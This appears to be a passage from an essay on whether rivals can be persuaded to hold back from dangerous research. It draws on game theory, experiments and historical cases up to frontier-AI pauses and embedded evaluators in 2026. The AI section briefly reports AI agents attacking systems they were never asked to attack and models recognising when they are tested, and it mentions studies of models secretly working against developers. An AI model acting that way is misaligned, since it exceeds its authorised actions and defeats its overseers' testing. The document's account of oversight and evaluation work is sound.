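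Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge is dangerous, but they study a different use of it. Their teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see whether a rival is still holding back and speed up if it isn't. Tan expects inspections to calm a race if they show that a rival is years from success, but thinks they might provoke a last dash by the side that is behind if they show that its rival is about to win.

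The model could understate or overstate how readily real firms would pace. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they cared about the wider losses from a disaster. But the model has only two firms, and a third could keep racing while the other two paced. It also assumes that firms know where the safety threshold is, which real companies can only guess, and that their own work can't speed up or slow down safety research.

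### How people behave in a race

Real people may not respond to danger as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also brought a larger immediate payoff. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6.

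The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

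| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either. Players were somewhat less careful at 10%, a setting the researchers added after the early results surprised them.

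The rival's last move better predicted what a player would do. In the main analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance. In the one they had planned, which allowed for differences between pairs, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker still, despite the paper's title. Being ahead made players more careful only in some circumstances, and that effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

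The payoffs help explain why a maximum risk of 90% had so little effect. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player could win by choosing Unsafe just once. Doing so carried only a 10% risk of a setback and had an expected payoff of about 99 units, compared with 59 for choosing Safe in every round and tying.

The experiment also provides little evidence about fear of a shared catastrophe, because a setback struck only a winner and a reckless player put nobody else's money at risk. It does suggest that people watch their rivals closely, which would matter in any assurance game. A version in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would be a much better test.

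### Which race are we in?

We can't tell which game people are in just from seeing them race. In the two-party example, both parties race at a cost of 400 because each gains by racing, at 1,500 because neither trusts the other, and at 3,000 only if they have underestimated the danger. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The cities' hurry doesn't show that the horses contain treasure.

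Whether fear of a shared catastrophe restrains a party depends partly on how much danger that party would add by joining a race already under way. If each party can have its own accident, as with laboratories working on a dangerous virus, a newcomer has a selfish reason to stay out. If the danger comes from a single discovery that someone will soon make anyway, one more competitor may add little danger, and the situation is closer to Tan's model.

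We would also need to know how decision-makers compare disaster with victory. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that disaster is plausibly at least 99 times as bad as winning is good, so even a 1% risk should favour a mutual pause. But a commenter on the post objects that for an individual leader, superintelligent AI could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. A leader who believes this might accept a large risk. A company that thinks only of its profits might too, as Fudenberg and Koh's lower region shows.

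Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many Americans believe they are in a race with China, but that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, and the two countries are in an assurance game, the United States could cause the race it fears by acting as though it had already begun.

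The most telling evidence would be how a party responds when it sees its rival slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma it would pull ahead, while in an assurance game it would slow down too, and stay slow even if it could cheat without being caught. Two rivals could learn something about each other by briefly pausing one kind of work, as long as each could check that the other had stopped. The work would have to be valuable enough to tempt them to cheat, because giving up something worthless doesn't show what a party would do when it has a lot to gain.

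## Does asking people to hold back work?

Researchers can test requests for restraint on students playing games for small sums or on households with air conditioners, and they can track companies that have promised to behave better. They can't repeatedly ask the world's laboratories to stop dangerous work and count how many comply. The stakes in these studies are tiny compared with a global catastrophe, but the results give some idea of how much people change their behavior when asked, and for how long.

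### A moral message in the laboratory

*Do the Right Thing* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2014) tested moral appeals on 320 students at Berkeley. They played 20 rounds in pairs, changing partners each time. In every round, each player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a joint account. The experimenters multiplied the joint account by 1.4 and split it equally, so a player who contributed a point got back only 0.7, and the partner got the other 0.7. Each player finished the round with 10 points if both kept everything and 14 if both contributed everything.

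After the tenth round, the players saw a message on their screens. They knew a computer had chosen it at random from five, so they had no reason to take it as a comment on their play. The table shows how average contributions changed.

| Message | Round 10 to round 11 | First ten rounds to last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | +0.54 | −0.82 |
| Game theory assumes that people maximise their own payoffs | −0.09 | −1.08 |
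| You could consider contributing all 10 points | +1.93 | −0.84 |
| Treat others as you would like them to treat you | +3.27 | +0.01 |
| Maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs | +2.50 | +0.37 |

The golden rule had the largest immediate effect, raising contributions from 1.11 points to 4.38, still less than half of what players could have given. A bare suggestion achieved more than half of that increase, but its effect wore off so quickly that over the next ten rounds it did no better than a blank screen. The effects of the two moral messages lasted longer, but by the final rounds the players who had read them were not giving significantly more than the others.

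Contributions can fall like this even if no one is completely selfish. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to conditional cooperators who want to contribute a little less than the others do. Suppose everyone gives 10 points in the first round, and in each later round gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round. By the tenth round, each person gives about 1.3 points.

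Two further experiments tested why the moral message worked. In one, only about half the players saw the golden rule, and everyone knew that any other player had at most a 50% chance of having seen it. Those who read it raised their contributions by 1.52 points instead of 3.27. In the other, some players read the golden rule knowing that their partner had seen a blank screen. They still raised their contributions by 2.10 points, compared with 0.26 for players who saw a blank screen themselves. The message therefore seems to change what people want to do as well as what they expect of others. An open letter that everyone in a profession knows the others have received should work better than the same words sent privately to each member.

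The students gave up very little by complying. Contributing all 10 points cost a player 3 points, or 25 cents, and players read exactly what to do moments before they did it. A research lab that abandons an experiment may lose years of work. Appeals have also done worse in the field. Dal Bó and Dal Bó note that field experiments on tax evasion found no effect from appeals to taxpayers' sense of duty, except one that mixed the appeal with other influences. They suggest that taxpayers may suspect the authority of wanting their money. A company that calls for a pause while it leads the market invites a similar suspicion of self-interest.

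### Adding a punishment

Fines changed behaviour much more in an experiment by Fehr and Gächter (1999), *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. They divided 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. Each token contributed to a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Nobody asked the students to contribute, and they could not talk to one another.

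Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, students saw what each member of their group had given and could then assign penalty points. Each point took away a tenth of the recipient's earnings for that round. The punisher also paid, from one token for one point to 30 tokens for ten points against the same person. Some students joined a new group at random every round, while others stayed with the same three people throughout.

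| Average contribution out of 20 | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Students paid to punish strangers, and they punished the worst free-riders hardest. A purely selfish player would never do this, because any improvement in the stranger's behaviour benefits somebody else. In the stable groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. The threat alone had some effect. When the experimenters introduced punishment halfway through a session, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had used it.

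These results are more favourable to punishment than those of Ostrom and colleagues, who found that fines without talk brought no net improvement. One possible reason is that Fehr and Gächter's players could easily see what good behaviour was, since the group did best when everyone contributed everything. Ostrom's players had to work out how much the group should invest and how to divide that amount among themselves. Higher contributions also don't guarantee higher earnings, because both the punisher and the person punished lose tokens. Scientists often disagree about which experiments are too dangerous, so penalties for risky research could easily punish people who believe they are acting responsibly.

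Penalties can also make an appeal last. Dal Bó and Dal Bó repeated their experiment with another 136 students, who could give up a quarter of a point to take one point from their partner. During the first ten rounds, contributions were higher than in the original experiment but still fell. After players read the golden rule, contributions roughly doubled, from about 3 points to about 6, and were still about 5 in the last round. Players who saw a blank message gave slightly less at the end than they had before seeing it.

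This is some of the best evidence for combining appeals with enforcement. The message gave players a standard, and the penalties let those who accepted it put pressure on those who didn't, without cutting their own contributions. But players still kept about half their points. They also saw exactly what their partner had done right after each round, while states can rarely observe one another's laboratories that closely or quickly.

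### Requests and prices in Kyoto

In *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives* (2018), Ito, Ida and Tanaka compared an appeal to save electricity with a financial incentive. In 2012 and 2013 they studied 691 households in Kyoto prefecture, Japan, where electricity was especially expensive to supply at times of peak demand. They randomly assigned 154 households to receive messages asking them to save electricity voluntarily during peak hours, which were 1 pm to 4 pm on certain summer days and 5 pm to 8 pm on certain winter days. Another 384 got no request but paid one of three higher prices during the same hours, and the remaining 153 were a control group. Smart meters recorded each household's use every half hour.

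The requests cut peak use by 8% at first, but after several more requests, the households that received them were using about as much as the control group. The higher prices cut use by 14% at the lowest rate and 17% at the highest, and these reductions lasted much better, continuing even after the special prices ended. In a survey, the households charged higher prices reported using appliances such as heaters and washing machines more efficiently, but there was no evidence that they had bought more efficient ones.

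The researchers stopped sending appeals for about three months, and when they resumed in winter, the response returned to its original level. Appeals could therefore work quite well if a government saves them for emergencies, such as a few hot afternoons when the grid is close to its limit, but they would work less well against a danger that requires people to hold back every day for years.

The 8% may also overstate how much the general public would respond. The researchers wrote to all 40,710 residential customers in the area, and 1,659 agreed to take part, though some were ineligible. Participants received about $240 and a free meter. They resembled a random sample of their neighbours in most of the ways the researchers measured, but people who volunteer for an energy study may be unusually willing to save energy when asked.

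### The chemical industry's promise

Unlike students and households, companies have competitors, shareholders and lawyers. They may also have a stronger reason to restrain one another, because an accident at one company can damage the whole industry's reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In polls, people who did not live near a plant hardly distinguished one chemical company from another.

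In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe its ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices, on subjects from waste to emergency planning. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

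The rules covered procedures in detail but results very little. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste, but each company decided how large they would be. A company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. It assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

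King and Lenox set out two opposing predictions. On the optimistic view, companies don't need formal penalties, because executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, gradually absorb new values and learn useful methods from one another. On the pessimistic view, dirty companies will join to hide among clean ones, and members will adopt the programme on paper without doing the expensive work. The programme could then make matters worse by acting as a "smoke screen". Before it existed, outsiders could learn something about a company from how it responded to public pressure, but they could learn much less once every member displayed the same commitment.

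King and Lenox compared members with non-members and concluded that opportunism could overcome even a powerful programme's informal pressure, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The comparison matters because the whole industry was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A member could therefore pollute less every year and truthfully report its progress even if the programme had achieved nothing.

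But companies chose whether to join the association, while Ito and colleagues assigned their households at random. Members may have differed from non-members in ways that affected their pollution, so this evidence is weaker than that from the experiments. It is more realistic, though, because the companies had real money at stake and the programme ran for years.

In reply to the criticism, the industry's representative told the Duke Chronicle that it had since replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping the programme fulfil its promise. He thinks that effective programmes usually rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more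 successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

The American nuclear power industry faced such a threat. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Competition law limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement, but a public regulator can impose the punishment for them.

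A shared reputation also gives companies only a partial reason to be careful. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company has a reason to free-ride. Very large companies may act anyway, much as Olson expected, because the industry's bad name could hurt them so much. King and Lenox give DuPont as an example. But a company protecting its reputation has most reason to fix problems the public can see, and the public can hardly see a small risk of a terrible accident until the accident happens.

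### When most people holding back is not enough

Dal Bó and Dal Bó's players benefited from every point their partner contributed. A Kyoto household that switched off its air conditioner eased the load on the grid even if its neighbours left theirs on, and a chemical plant that released less waste did some good regardless of what other plants released. Partial compliance helps in all these cases, but it helps much less against some other dangers.

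Collective-risk experiments give a group a target, and the players stand to lose what they have kept if the group misses it. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players started with 40 units each and could put zero, two or four units towards preventing runaway climate change in each of ten rounds. A group of 11 needed 220 units, which it would reach if everyone gave two units every round. If ten players did this and the eleventh gave nothing, the group would miss the target by 20 units and the ten players' contributions would be wasted.

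However, the others can make up the difference. If each of the ten gives four units instead of two in a single round, they collect the missing 20. The players therefore need to know whether enough of the others are willing to contribute, and according to the title, letting them share their sentiment and outlook overcame their inaction. These messages came from people who had their own money at risk and could give more if the group fell behind. Careful laboratories in a dangerous field can't make up for a reckless one in this way, because once they have stopped their own risky experiments, they can't hold back any further.

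The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ran two informal tests of restraint for his *Scientific American* column, later reprinted with a commentary in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). First he invited 20 friends to play a prisoner's dilemma by post. Each person made a single choice, which counted against all 19 others. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. Hofstadter hoped they would reason that clear thinkers in identical positions must reach the same answer, and therefore cooperate. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

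In June 1983 Hofstadter opened a "Luring Lottery" to the public. The prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries, and a person could claim any number of entries by writing the number on a postcard. His column had just explained why people in such situations should hold back, although the invitation playfully urged readers to enter as often as they liked. Hofstadter estimated that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. Ideally, each of them would have rolled an imaginary die with 6,667 faces and entered only if a chosen face came up. Probably only one or two postcards would then have arrived, and the average prize would have been nearly $520,000.

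More than 2,000 cards arrived. Of these, 1,133 claimed a single entry, but 33 claimed a million and 14 claimed a googolplex, a number with far more digits than the observable universe has atoms. Other readers filled their cards with definitions of numbers so enormous that Hofstadter could not tell which was the largest, and the prize shrank to practically nothing.

The people who claimed one entry could not have saved the prize. If theirs had been the only postcards, it would have been about $883. One more card claiming a million entries would have cut it to just under a dollar. The lottery is poor evidence about how people would treat a serious danger, since the entrants had nothing to lose and many clearly enjoyed inventing huge numbers. But it shows that restraint by a thousand people can matter very little when anyone may join and there is no limit on the damage one person can do.

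Hofstadter also describes a thought experiment by his friend Bob Wolf in which holding back works only if everyone does it. Twenty people sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Anyone who presses the button gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worth more on average only if the chance that all 19 others do the same is more than 10%. If they decide independently, each of them must be about 89% likely to hold back. With 100 people, each would have to be nearly 98% likely.

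Hofstadter worried that the players would talk themselves out of holding back. A player who suspects that one of the others might waver begins to waver too, then realises that everyone else is probably having the same thought. He called this "reverberant doubt". A warning that even one defector would ruin everything could make the doubt worse.

#### How much partial compliance helps

Real dangers often lie between these extremes. Even when one violator can cause the whole disaster, having fewer violators makes the disaster less likely. Here is the chance of disaster for the 100 parties from the earlier example, at three levels of risk.

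| Parties that hold back | Each act carries a 0.1% risk | 1% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.5% |
| 90 | 1.0% | 10% | 65% |
| 99 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The value of partial compliance depends on how likely each act is to cause the disaster, not only on whether a single act could. When each act is fairly safe, persuading half the parties to hold back removes almost half the danger, so an appeal that achieves this is well worth making even though the remaining parties could still cause the whole disaster. But if each act carries a 10% risk, persuading half the parties achieves almost nothing, and even persuading 90 of them leaves disaster more likely than not.

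Even strong social pressure may not be enough to prevent the most dangerous acts, where everyone must hold back. In the last round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment with stable groups and punishment, 82.5% of players contributed everything they had. That is a good result when every token benefits the group, but all four members contributed everything in only five of the ten groups. If each person in a group of ten independently had an 82.5% chance of complying, all ten would comply only about 15% of the time.

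The table doesn't account for the possibility that someone else will do the work if one party holds back, as in Glover's example of the weapons scientist.

If the work really does stop, an appeal that persuades most of the parties can at least delay harm. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10% chance every year of releasing a deadly virus. The chance of getting through three years without any release is only about 4%. If eight of them stop, it rises to 53%. That could save many lives if a vaccine will be ready in three years, but over 30 years the two remaining laboratories would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding a release.

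## Four times scientists and companies were asked to hold back

Nuclear physicists in 1939, molecular biologists in 1974, flu researchers in 2012 and AI companies since 2023 have all been asked to hold back from work that might endanger the wider world. They had far more to lose by agreeing than a student in an experiment or a household with an air conditioner. To compare their responses, we need to know what each appeal required, what someone could gain by refusing, how many could refuse, and whether anyone could detect or punish a refusal.

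### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction could spread from nucleus to nucleus and might power a bomb. He feared that Nazi Germany would build one first.

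On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was likely to look for these neutrons, and suggested that physicists might have to keep such results out of the journals. Joliot-Curie did not reply. His team found the neutrons and announced them in *Nature* in March.

By then Szilard and Enrico Fermi had also found them, at Columbia University. Fermi disliked secrecy, but he agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. At the end of March, Szilard's allies cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to the journals as usual, so that each had a dated claim to the discovery, but that the journals wait to print them. Joliot-Curie's team answered that this was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work in Washington. Both groups published in April. The French paper estimated that each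 split released about 3.5 neutrons, but the true figure is about 2.5.

Joliot-Curie had a lot to gain by publishing. In 1932 he and his wife Irène had produced neutrons without recognising them, and James Chadwick in England got the credit and a Nobel prize. His team also hoped to turn fission into a source of power, and applied for patents in May 1939. Nobody could punish him for refusing to withhold his results. Only a handful of laboratories were competing, but a single refusal made it pointless for the others to withhold theirs.

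In the last week of April, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive, and the education ministry called physicists to a meeting in Berlin. The French papers helped prompt this. But withholding them would probably have gained little time, since Germans had discovered fission themselves and any capable laboratory could look for the neutrons within weeks.

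Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, the first element heavier than uranium and a step toward the discovery of plutonium. British physicists protested. That summer the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review papers on uranium. Journal editors sent it papers before printing them, and it held back the sensitive ones, many of which appeared after the war with their original dates. The government soon took over the research, and physicists had to agree to secrecy to work on the bomb project.

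Breit's committee offered authors much the same protection that Joliot-Curie had turned down. But this time editors controlled what was published, and most of the physicists wanted to help defeat Germany. These two changes came at about the same time, so we can't tell how much of the success to credit to the committee.

The silence may have misled the German project. Fermi had found that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor, and Szilard insisted on keeping the result secret. Walther Bothe in Germany got a discouraging result, probably because his graphite was impure, and the Germans relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them. But the silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin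 to urge him to build a bomb.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA that would multiply inside bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium might pick up genes from a tumour virus and escape from the laboratory. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already put off an experiment of this kind after colleagues objected.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. Several of the signers were among the people best placed to do the experiments, so they were giving something up themselves.

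A laboratory that ignored the letter might have published striking results before anyone else. The research could also make money. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method, and the patent eventually earned Stanford and the University of California about $250 million.

Dozens of laboratories could soon have done the experiments they were asked not to do, many more than were studying neutrons in 1939. As far as anyone knows, they all complied. One reason is that they needed one another's materials. Stanley Cohen, who supplied a piece of DNA that many of them wanted, asked them to promise in writing not to use it for the most worrying experiments or pass it on. Biologists also hear what their rivals are doing at meetings and from visitors, and nearly all of them depended on public money. In Britain, the Medical Research Council told its own scientists to stop.

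In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to drop the restrictions. On the last evening, lawyers explained that laboratories might be liable if their workers or the public fell ill, which made a strong impression on the scientists. The next day most participants backed a graded system, in which experiments that seemed riskier needed stricter containment, for example by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits.

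In 1976 NIH made similar rules a condition of its grants. A scientist who broke them could now lose funding as well as the respect of colleagues. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unapproved gene treatment on two patients abroad. He lost several grants and resigned as a department head. Private companies didn't have to follow the rules, though many promised to.

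The appeal succeeded, because the scientists held back for almost two years before those rules existed. But they had good reason to expect rules, since the letter included a request for them, and the full deferral was a small sacrifice. It covered a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, and biologists could continue their other work. NIH began to relax its rules in 1978 as evidence built up that most of the work was safe.

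The deferral also applied only to people working openly. Soviet biologists came to Asilomar while their government was secretly building Biopreparat, an organisation that would use the new genetics to develop weapons. Nobody at the conference could see that work or cut off its funding.

### Bird flu research since 2012

The flu researchers' pause was partly a defence of their own field. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made the airborne H5N1 viruses described earlier. Late in 2011 an American advisory board asked journals to leave out the details. In January 2012 both team leaders and 37 other researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. In the same statement they defended the value of the work and asked for time to explain it.

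The researchers extended the pause to about a year and seem to have kept to it. Few laboratories had the equipment and skill for these experiments, and the leading ones had signed. The researchers also had selfish reasons to stop. NIH paid for much of the work and was reviewing its policy, so a laboratory that carried on could have provoked stricter rules for everyone. The two team leaders also gave up less than it might seem, because they had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm. Both papers came out in the spring and early summer of 2012. The pause was voluntary, but the Dutch government required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before he sent his paper to the journal.

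In October 2014, after a series of accidents at American government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It encouraged everyone else in the field to pause voluntarily. NIH ordered 18 existing projects to stop and later exempted several of them. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when officials began reviewing such proposals one by one. The government later approved flu projects at both of the original laboratories.

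A funder can enforce a pause for years, but only on people who need its money. In 2022 scientists at Boston University altered a coronavirus without first clearing the experiment with NIH, and the university argued that it did not need clearance because it had paid for the work itself.

American policy has since relied less on requests. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a stricter policy. The order also ended federal funding for this research in countries such as China and Iran, and let the government bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years. For research without federal funding, it only directed officials to develop a strategy and to propose legislation where they lacked the authority to act.

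### Frontier AI, 2023–26

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model. The pause was supposed to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

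No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter and made no further commitment. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he founded a new AI company.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks the request was premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Slowing down to study them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

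#### Promises to pause alone

The companies did make conditional promises. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, except in extreme emergencies. In December 2023, OpenAI promised to stop developing a model if its risks remained "critical" after safeguards were added.

Both companies later made allowances for competition. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if others did not. It would now consider delaying if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Bostrom raised the same worry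 about a developer who drops out of a race.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies made a similar point by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research might soon speed up beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, rather than asking their employers to stop. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, which is what a public appeal can contribute in an assurance game.

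#### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, a few days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the technology. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

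He did not propose to stop training. By "pacing" he means advancing slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately and alone.
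2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this could break competition law, so it would need help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of the third step. Amodei thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. An agreement to test models before release would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still, though he argues that a country gives up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress.

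The order of the steps fits an assurance game, because evaluators could show each company whether its rivals were holding back. But the step Anthropic took alone doesn't require it to slow down. Anthropic left the limits on speed to the two steps that need other people's agreement.

Two rivals endorsed the essay almost at once, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, whose data centres had Anthropic as a major customer, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, however, accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic, a version of the cartel objection.

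On 29 September the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of protection they accepted:

- controls on models during training and use
- an internal team to check that those controls work
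- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

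#### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test a model mostly when it was finished, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious harm while a company is still using it internally. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to problems, which outsiders can't learn from the model alone. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. The attack on Hugging Face came from an earlier stage of development, so testing the final version could not have prevented it.

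Anthropic's arrangement began in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, now had employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The six-person METR team has company laptops and office space. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. It can remove certain categories of information, such as customers' data and the design of its models, but METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

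On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the plans for all four.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines |
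|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice (six people, four months) |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating (six weeks) |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

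Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Each assessor gets access for a particular project instead of the general access an employee has, and has limited freedom to publish. Apollo Research, for example, can't report what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can make the refusal public.

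In early December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

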